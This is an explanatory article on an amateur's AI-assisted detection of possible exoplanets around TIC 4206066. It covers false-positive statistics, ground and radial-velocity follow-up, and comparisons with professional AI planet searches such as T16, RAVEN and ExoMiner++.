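As an example with invented numbers, suppose that among a million stars like TIC 4206066, 500 have a planet that causes dips like these. Another 400 have a faint binary nearby that causes dips of the right depth, but only 20 of those also match the duration and shape. Another 30 have an unseen companion star with a planet that causes matching dips. Of the 550 stars with matching dips, 50 are false positives, or 9%. Now suppose a sharp image excludes nine tenths of the possible binaries and companions. Only 5 false positives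 remain among 505 stars, so the false positive probability falls to 1%, even though the image reveals nothing new about the planet itself.

TRICERATOPS, a program written for TESS candidates, does this calculation using models of how many stars and binaries the galaxy contains. Validation usually requires a false-positive probability below 1.5% and a probability below 0.1% that the dips come from a known neighboring star.

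Zong Lang, Demory and colleagues (2026) used it in *TOI-4616 b* to validate a planet 1.22 times as wide as Earth that orbits a small red star every 1.55 days. The TESS data contained 68 transits. The TESS measurements included some light from a neighboring star 6.8 arcseconds away, so the team used ground-based telescopes that could separate the two stars. They list transit observations from 11 nights, made with mirrors 1 to 2 metres wide.

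Some of those telescopes recorded the transit in several colors at once. Because a planet is dark, it blocks nearly the same fraction of the star's light in every color. A blended binary usually contains stars of different colors, so its dip is deeper in some colors than in others. The team also took 9,000 speckle exposures with a 3.5-metre telescope in Arizona.

The final false-positive probability was 1.35%, only just below the threshold. The planet therefore counts as validated, but if the program's assumptions are right, there is still roughly a 1 in 74 chance that it is something else.

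Vora's candidate is a good comparison because its star, an orange dwarf of magnitude 10.0, is probably much like TIC 4206066. Its false-positive probability is 0.3%, give or take 0.4 percentage points, which is lower than that of TOI-4616 b. Vora still calls it a candidate because nobody has taken a high-resolution image of the star. That seems right, since the probability is only as reliable as the program's estimate for companions that nobody has looked for.

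Vora and Tripp, both independent researchers, ran TRICERATOPS, so Rabtsevych could too. The result would mean little until the dips are well established, because the program compares astronomical explanations for a dip without testing whether the dip is real. It could therefore give a very low false-positive probability to a signal produced by noise or a bad flattening step.

If the 11.13-day signal is real, it could strengthen the case for the other candidate. False positives occur more or less randomly among stars, while planets often come in groups, so a candidate is much less likely to be false if its star has another good one. Astronomers sometimes reduce the false-positive probability by a factor of ten or more for this reason. Rabtsevych can't use that argument yet, because the 11.13-day signal may be left over from the first.

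### What can telescopes on the ground see?

Ground-based telescopes would struggle to detect dips this shallow. A 345 ppm dip dims the star by about one part in 2,900, and a 200 ppm dip dims it by one part in 5,000. During a single night, thin cloud, dust and moisture change the amount of light reaching the telescope by far more than that. Observers correct for this by comparing the target with other stars in the same image, but a bright star often has no equally bright neighbor of the same color in view. The remaining errors are commonly several hundred ppm and can last for hours, as a transit does.

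The transits of TOI-4616 b, for example, are about 3,500 ppm deep, ten times as deep as the ones expected here. But one instrument, on a 1.5-metre telescope in Tenerife, had such persistent errors that the team couldn't get a stable depth with a simple model. After a more complex correction, the dip agreed with the TESS data, but the measurements were still too poor to compare its depth in different colors.

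The dips are also hard to schedule from the ground. Each dip at TIC 4206066 comes about four hours later in the day than the one before, so an observer with eight-hour nights can catch the whole two-hour dip, plus an hour on either side, about once every 19 days. A space telescope would do better. CHEOPS, which *Searching for hot water world candidates with CHEOPS* used for TOI-2211, observes one bright star at a time and should be able to detect a dip this shallow.

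Ground telescopes are much better at checking the neighbors. A fainter star has to lose a larger fraction of its own light to cause the same dip in the TESS data:

neighbor's dip = TESS depth × (target's brightness / neighbor's brightness)

To cause the dips, a neighbor 100 times fainter than TIC 4206066 would have to dim by 3.5%, and one 1,000 times fainter by 35%. A star more than 2,900 times fainter couldn't cause them even if it went dark. An observer can test the neighbors by measuring their brightness during a predicted dip. If one of them dims by the right amount, that candidate is a false positive. If none does, the source must be the target or something too close to it to separate, usually within an arcsecond or two.

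A well-equipped amateur could realistically do this, at least for the brighter neighbors, and can use the times Rabtsevych published for November to extend the schedule to later nights. A star that TESS observes in November is also high in the night sky then. Observers probably have until about February before the star gets too close to the Sun.

### Weighing the planet

A planet and its star both orbit their shared centre of mass, so the star moves in a small circle while the planet moves in a large one. As the star comes toward us, its light shifts very slightly toward blue, and as it moves away, toward red. A spectrograph measures this shift in thousands of dark lines in the star's spectrum. For a circular orbit that we see edge-on, the star's top speed is

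speed = 0.0895 m/s × m / (M^⅔ × P^⅓)

where m is the planet's mass in Earths, M is the star's mass in Suns and P is the period in years. For a planet of three Earth masses, a star of 0.8 solar masses and a period of 3.18 days, the answer is 1.5 metres per second, about the pace of a brisk walk. On the detector of a typical planet-hunting spectrograph, the lines move by something like a five-hundredth of a pixel.

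The T16 project, which found the 10,000 new TESS candidates, confirmed a hot Jupiter, but that was a much easier job. A planet with Jupiter's mass on a 3.18-day orbit would move a star of 0.8 solar masses at about 160 metres per second, 100 times as fast as the planet in the calculation above would.

A few spectrographs can measure 1.5 metres per second for a star of magnitude 8 to 10. HARPS, on a 3.6-metre telescope in Chile, is accurate to about 1 metre per second. ESPRESSO, at the Very Large Telescope, also in Chile, can reach a few tenths of a metre per second. If the star isn't too far south, HARPS-N in the Canary Islands, NEID in Arizona and the Keck Planet Finder in Hawaii could also observe it.

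Nobody needs to catch the whole motion in one measurement. If the observations are spread evenly over the orbit, the number needed is about

2 × (error of one measurement / error wanted in the speed)²

Measuring a signal of 1.5 metres per second to within 20% requires a final error of 0.3 metres per second. If each measurement has an error of 1.5 metres per second, including the star's own variability, this takes about 50 measurements. At 20 minutes each, they need about 17 hours of telescope time, spread over many nights. If the error is 3 metres per second, it takes 200 measurements, and few committees would grant that much time for one small planet.

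The transits make measuring the star's motion a bit easier because they fix the period and phase of the orbit. The star should move fastest toward or away from us a quarter of an orbit, or about 19 hours, before and after each transit, so astronomers can concentrate their observations then.

This measurement could also distinguish a rocky planet from a watery one. A rocky planet of 3.5 Earth masses would move the smaller stand-in star at about 2.0 metres per second, and a half-water planet of 1.5 Earth masses would move it at about 0.8. An error of 0.3 metres per second would be small enough to tell them apart, though not by a wide margin.

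Spots on the star could ruin the velocity measurements, because they distort the spectral lines as they rotate into and out of view, which looks like motion. If TIC 4206066 were as spotted as TOI-3686 and rotated as fast, the false motion could be tens of metres per second. Astronomers can sometimes model this effect, but they would choose a less spotted star if they had one. The slow changes in the TESS light curve, which Rabtsevych already has, should show how spotted TIC 4206066 is.

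Velocity measurements can also suggest a planet that doesn't transit. TOI-2211 has a possible second planet of this kind, with a period of 15.6 days. *Searching for hot water world candidates with CHEOPS* checked the TESS data at the times when that planet should have crossed the star and found no transit, although TESS should have been able to detect one. Without a transit, the researchers have no radius for the candidate. The 11.13-day candidate at TIC 4206066 does show dips, but its effect on the star's velocity could be hard to measure. A planet of three Earth masses there would move the star at only about 1 metre per second, so a campaign designed for the inner planet might not settle whether the outer one exists.

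### Who is checking TIC 4206066?

Wright's article doesn't name any professional team that is checking the star. It quotes Hardegree-Ullman about confirmation in general but doesn't say that he has examined these dips. The only professional involvement it reports is the approved TESS request.

Astronomers share images, spectra and light curves of TESS candidates on a public website called ExoFOP, where Zong Lang and colleagues put their data for TOI-4616. The site also lists candidates from outside the official TESS list, as "community TESS objects of interest". A listing would put a candidate where people with telescope time look for targets, though it wouldn't make the candidate any more likely to be a planet. Neither Wright nor PCWPlus mentions whether Rabtsevych has submitted his candidates.

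Hardegree-Ullman told Gizmodo that false positives are difficult to rule out because there are many candidates, astronomers compete for telescopes, and some stars are too faint for current telescopes to get a useful signal from anything except the transit. The T16 search alone has left 10,090 candidates that need further checks, according to Eos' *astronomers find 10000 potential new exoplanets*.

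TIC 4206066 is close and should be bright enough for the best spectrographs, which gives it an advantage over most new TESS candidates. It would still have to compete for telescope time. Observatories typically invite proposals once or twice a year, and a committee may well prefer a cooler or stranger planet to a hot one 1.4 times as wide as Earth. An image and two or three spectra are much easier to get than 50 precise velocity measurements, so if the planet is real, it will probably be validated before its mass is measured.

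Hardegree-Ullman also thinks that AI tools "won't necessarily be helpful" for confirming planets. He is right about the slowest part, waiting for telescopes. But a coding agent could do much of the preparation, such as measuring the center of light, looking up Gaia's velocities, running TRICERATOPS and working out which neighbors an observer should watch on which night. A proposal with those results would have a better chance of being accepted than one based on the dips alone.

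## How does this search compare with other AI searches for planets?

Rabtsevych's search was small by professional standards. The largest recent search covered about 430 times as many stars, and another has produced 118 validated planets. His main advantage was probably newer data, because none of the big searches described here had reached Sector 98. Other people have also used general-purpose AI agents to look for planets, and their new candidates, like his, are unconfirmed.

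### Programs built to find planets

Princeton's T16 project is the biggest of these searches. In *The T16 Planet Hunt*, Roth, Hartman and colleagues (2026) searched 83.7 million light curves from TESS's first year, covering 54.4 million stars. They included stars down to magnitude 16, about 10,000 times fainter than the faintest visible to the naked eye.

Their program looked for repeating dips and passed the results to a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on whether a signal comes from a planet, an eclipsing binary or neither. The team trained it on known planets and binaries, and on fake dips they had added to real light curves. When they tested the main version on signals that were not in the training data, it recognized 87% of the transits.

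Further automatic checks removed weak signals, dips that several neighboring stars shared, and periods that turned up on suspiciously many stars on the same detector. About 50,000 signals passed both a trained classifier and these checks. The team then inspected them by eye and compared them with catalogues of eclipsing binaries, which removed nearly three quarters of them and left 13,880.

The final list has 11,554 candidates, 10,091 of them new. Most are hot Jupiters. The team has confirmed one, which blocks about 9,200 ppm of its star's light, 27 times as much as we'd expect from Rabtsevych's candidate. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from this one confirmation how many of the others are false.

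RAVEN, from the University of Warwick in Britain, covered fewer stars but validated more of its signals. Its developers trained it on hundreds of thousands of simulated planets and false positives. The same program finds signals, checks them and validates them statistically. According to the University of Warwick's *AI approach uncovers dozens of hidden planets in NASA’s TESS data*, RAVEN searched 2.2 million stars from TESS's first four years for planets with periods under 16 days. It validated 118 planets, of which 31 were new detections and the other 87 were presumably already listed as candidates. It also found more than 2,000 good candidates, nearly half of them new.

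NASA's ExoMiner++ is instead a neural network that grades dips NASA's standard software has already found, so it can't discover a signal that the software missed. It uses much the same evidence as a human expert, including the folded light curve, the odd and even dips and the images.

Most of this model's roughly 7,000 candidates, which Wright called exoplanets, are repeats. In *ExoMiner++ on TESS with Transfer Learning from Kepler*, Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues (2025) ran the model on 147,568 signals, and it classed 7,330 as planet candidates. The same candidate gets a new entry each time NASA's software detects it in another sector or combination of sectors. The 7,330 entries correspond to 1,987 separate candidates, all but 50 already on public lists.

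ExoMiner++ is meant to help astronomers decide which candidates to observe first. It classed 1,797 of 2,506 official candidates as likely planets, so astronomers short of telescope time could leave the other 709 until later.

*ExoMiner++ 2.0* (Martinho, Valizadegan and colleagues, 2026), a newer version, scored about 150,000 signals from the full-frame images, and 2,831 scored above 0.5. Only 58 of those, or 2%, would be planets less than 1.7 times as wide as Earth. Rabtsevych's 3.18-day candidate, if real, is in this size range, where these searches rarely find planets.

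| Program | What it went through | New candidates | Validated or confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T16 | 54.4 million stars | 10,091 | 1 confirmed |
| RAVEN | 2.2 million stars | nearly 1,000 | 118 validated |
| ExoMiner++ | 147,568 signals | 50 | none in the catalogue paper |
| Rabtsevych's search | 126,000 stars | 2 | none |

The professional teams also tested their programs on signals whose cause they already knew. The press reports mention no such test of the programs that Rabtsevych's agents wrote. A simple test would be to add 1,000 fake dips, each 345 ppm deep, to light curves from Sector 98 and count how many the search finds.

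### Why had nobody flagged TIC 4206066?

Somebody may have found the 3.18-day signal before Rabtsevych. Wright describes the possible planet as "unidentified" but doesn't mention which lists Rabtsevych checked. For the candidate at GJ 774, Tripp searched the official and community lists on ExoFOP, the NASA Exoplanet Archive, a second planet catalogue, the ExoMiner++ and RAVEN catalogues, and the published papers about both stars. Rabtsevych should do the same and also check T16's list. If one of these sources already includes the signal, he could no longer claim to have found it first, but the signal would become more credible.

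If the star isn't on any of the lists, the simplest explanation is that the searches covered different data. The press reports mention observations of TIC 4206066 in 2018, in 2020 and in Sector 98.

| Program | 2018 | 2020 | Sector 98 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T16 | Yes | No | No | Searched each sector alone |
| RAVEN | If it included the star | If it included the star | No | 2.2 million stars |
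| ExoMiner++ | Only if NASA chose the star for two-minute data | Same | No | Needs a signal from NASA's software |
| ExoMiner++ 2.0, full images | No | No | No | Sectors 36 to 72 only |

T16 probably included the star, since its sample covered nearly everything brighter than magnitude 16 that TESS observed that year. But it required a signal-to-noise ratio above 10 in a single sector, and TIC 4206066's dips of 345 ppm would reach only 9.2 with the noise assumed earlier. T16's method of flattening light curves also tends to make a planet look about 10% smaller. That makes the dips about 19% shallower and lowers the ratio to 7.5. T16 also counts slowly varying errors as noise, so the ratio it calculated would probably be even lower.

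The signal would have passed T16's threshold only if the star's hourly noise was below about 110 ppm, which is quite possible for a star this bright. If T16 didn't list the signal, that would be weak evidence that the star is noisier, or the dips shallower, than Wright's word "unmistakable" suggests. The random forest also misses some real transits, and a person may have rejected this one by eye.

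A miss by RAVEN would be harder to explain, because it covered both 2018 and 2020 and both candidates have periods well under its 16-day limit. If it combined the two years, the signal-to-noise ratio would be about 13, well above what most searches need. With 200 ppm dips the ratio would be 7.5, and a cautious program might reject the signal. The university's article doesn't give RAVEN's detection threshold or the team's criteria for choosing the 2.2 million stars, so TIC 4206066 may not have been among them.

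The candidates' absence from the ExoMiner++ catalogues is the easiest to explain. The first catalogue covers only stars with two-minute data, and Rabtsevych had to request two-minute measurements in November, which suggests that TIC 4206066 wasn't a regular target. The full-image catalogue starts with Sector 36, which TESS observed in March 2021, and ends before Sector 98, so it leaves out both the older data and Sector 98.

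NASA's standard software may nevertheless have detected the dips. NASA makes light curves from the full images for up to 160,000 stars per sector, and Martinho and colleagues write that it has searched these for transits since Sector 36. Rabtsevych's set of 126,000 stars is about the right size to be the Sector 98 batch. If it is, the 3.18-day signal could be in NASA's raw results for that sector without anyone having examined it, as happened with the signal at GJ 774.

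The star's brightness doesn't explain the omission, since some earlier searches of the full images went as faint as magnitude 13.5 and TIC 4206066 should be far brighter than that. Roth and colleagues count at least twelve projects that make light curves from these images, so several have probably already measured this star. But a shallow signal in a few widely separated sectors is easy to miss, especially for programs that search one sector at a time. Roth and colleagues plan to combine sectors, partly to find smaller planets.

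### Other people with AI agents

The closest comparisons are two searches that OpenAI described on 24 November 2026 in *Searching for distant planets with Astra*. OpenAI makes the tools involved and employs one of the two searchers, so it has an interest in presenting the searches favourably. Most of the press coverage repeats its account.

That employee is Kevin Bond, whose Codex program flagged more than 200 signals among about 100,000 Kepler stars. He singled out two, according to 凤凰网. The first comes from KIC 5689121, a star about half as wide as the Sun that dims every 13.8 days. A planet 2.4 times as wide as Earth could cause this. The second comes from KIC 6691030, a fainter star that dims every 4.8 days, which would fit a planet smaller than Neptune.

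Bond's first signal should be easier to study than Rabtsevych's in two ways. A planet of that size would block about 1,900 ppm of the light from a star half as wide as the Sun, more than five times the depth we'd expect at TIC 4206066. Kepler also observed its original field for about four years, long enough for around 100 transits at 13.8-day intervals, compared with about 25 recorded dips for Rabtsevych's candidate. But a fainter star gives noisier measurements, which could cancel much of this advantage.

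The SETI Institute astronomer's rerun of Bond's search makes a programming error unlikely, though an eclipsing binary would have shown up in the rerun too. The program found ten confirmed planets among the 100,000 stars, but to judge how good it is, we'd also need to know how many it missed.

Vishal Gajjar, also of the SETI Institute, is encouraged by the first checks. He thinks amateurs with AI can help astronomers explore a supplementary Kepler catalogue of stars that were not among the telescope's original targets. Bond's two stars may come from that catalogue. If so, Bond and Rabtsevych both benefited from searching data that professionals had examined less thoroughly.

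Ethan Byrd, founder of the email-infrastructure startup Primitive, searched far more stars than Rabtsevych. He tried several AI models and settled on OpenAI's Astra, which he used to review published search methods and write the software. The software searched data on about 19 million stars from TESS and other public archives, and the first round produced 49 candidates.

That is one candidate for every 390,000 stars, while T16 found a new one for every 5,400. Byrd's filters may have been much stricter, or he may have excluded everything on T16's list. He certainly needed a high threshold, because extending the earlier estimate to 19 million stars gives around 900 lucky signals above a threshold of 6 and about one above 7. The coverage doesn't include the threshold he used.

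None of Bond's or Byrd's new candidates is confirmed (TechRepublic, *OpenAI's Codex, Astra Help Astronomers Spot Possible Exoplanets*, 2026). Confirmation would take months to years, according to 송 (*코덱스 쓴 아마추어 천문학자, NASA 자료서 외계행성 후보 찾았지만 확정은 아직 없다*, 2026). A forecast like Rabtsevych's would be harder for Bond to test, because Kepler stopped observing in 2018 and he would need another telescope to look for new dips.

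### What happens to most signals

The Wanderers pilot found no candidates, but it published the reason each repeating signal failed. Of the 23 strong signals, 17 came from pulsing stars, which swell and shrink regularly, and three were faults in the data. The other three were an eclipsing binary, light from a neighboring star, and a set of dips that didn't match each other.

The most common of these problems, a pulsing star, is unlikely at TIC 4206066. Orange dwarfs don't normally pulse strongly enough to matter here, and a pulsing star usually brightens and fades throughout its cycle instead of dimming for two hours and then staying steady for three days. The neighboring star is a bigger concern.

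The pilot also found 301 single dips. Many occurred on lots of stars at the same moment, so the spacecraft must have caused them. Others came from giant stars, which are so wide that a planet's dip would be too shallow to see. AI agents caught several of these problems, and the Wanderers team turned each one into an automatic check.

Wanderers also has the most useful figures on how well general-purpose agents judge TESS signals. The team gave them 100 signals whose causes were known, and fixed the scoring rules before any agent saw the data. Working alone, agents using three different models were right 83% to 86% of the time. LEO-Vetter, an existing automatic tool, was right 80% of the time. With only 100 signals, each figure is uncertain by 5 to 8 percentage points, so the agents may be no better than LEO-Vetter. The agents also fell short of the target the team set in advance.

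When most signals are false positives, an agent with 85% accuracy can still approve more false positives than planets. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 signals are planets, and the agent judges both planets and false positives correctly 85% of the time. It would approve 85 planets and 135 false positives.

Wanderers got 93% when two models judged each signal and a stronger one settled disagreements. In the same example, that system would pass 93 planets and 63 false positives. The team treats this result as exploratory and wants to repeat it on new signals. The result lends some support to Rabtsevych's practice of checking one model against another, though his models weren't judging the signal blind.

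Wolk also used Claude to find a dwarf planet candidate in the outer solar system. It appears in images as a moving point of light, so Wolk could calculate where it should have been years ago and look for it there. Old data can't confirm or rule out Rabtsevych's candidate in the same way, because TESS images don't show the planet itself.

### More searchers, same telescopes

Amateurs still have plenty of planets to find. The RAVEN team estimates that 9% to 10% of Sun-like stars have a planet with a period of less than 16 days. Perhaps one in 20 of those planets transits its star as seen from Earth. If Rabtsevych's 126,000 stars were all like the Sun, about 600 would have a close-in planet that transits. Most of those planets would be too small to detect in one sector of TESS data, but they would become easier to find each time TESS observes their stars again.

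Coding agents remove one of the main obstacles to looking for planets, which is having to write search software. Wright suggests such tools could open planet discovery to people outside the scientific establishment, which seems right for the search itself.

The objection is that astronomers already have more candidates than they can check. T16 alone more than doubled the number of known TESS candidates. Astronomers have confirmed one of its new candidates as a planet, using seven velocity measurements from a 6.5-metre telescope over two observing campaigns. If the other 10,090 each needed seven measurements and the telescope could make 25 a night, checking them all would take about 2,800 nights, or nearly eight years with no cloudy nights and no other users. Roth and colleagues themselves warn that following up large numbers of very faint stars will be difficult.

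So far, though, amateurs have added very little to this backlog. Rabtsevych, Bond and Byrd have 53 candidates between them, about half a percent of T16's total. The main risk is that many more people will run loose searches. If 100 people each searched a different set of 126,000 stars with a threshold of 6, they would find around 600 signals from random noise alone. People who found something would be much more likely to post their results than people who found nothing.

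An astronomer might reasonably prefer one good candidate around a bright star to hundreds around faint ones. TIC 4206066 is probably around magnitude 10, while the star of T16's confirmed planet is magnitude 14.5, so a telescope would receive about 60 times as much light from TIC 4206066. But a planet this small would move its star far less than a hot Jupiter does, making that motion harder to detect.

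Hardegree-Ullman's view that AI will help more with searching for planets than with confirming them holds for confirmation by mass measurement. But AI is already helping to confirm planets by the catalogues' looser definition, which includes statistical validation. RAVEN used AI models and existing TESS data to validate 118 planets, and the NASA Exoplanet Archive lists at least one of them as confirmed. Roth and colleagues counted 760 confirmed TESS planets in March 2026, and the total has since reached 1,000. RAVEN's planets could account for up to half of the increase.

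This won't necessarily strengthen the case for the candidates at TIC 4206066. RAVEN is a tested program that uses a large set of simulated false positives, and Claude Code can't provide the same assurance just by running more of its own checks.

Amateur astronomers can do some of the follow-up. Science News' *Citizen scientists make cosmic discoveries with a global telescope network* describes hobbyists who coordinate observations through a network of small telescopes. In January, Iván Venzor in Monterrey, Mexico, was one of about a dozen people who saw a possible Jupiter-sized planet cross its star. Planets that size make up much of T16's list, so networks like this could check some of its brighter candidates. At TIC 4206066, they could probably check only the neighboring stars.
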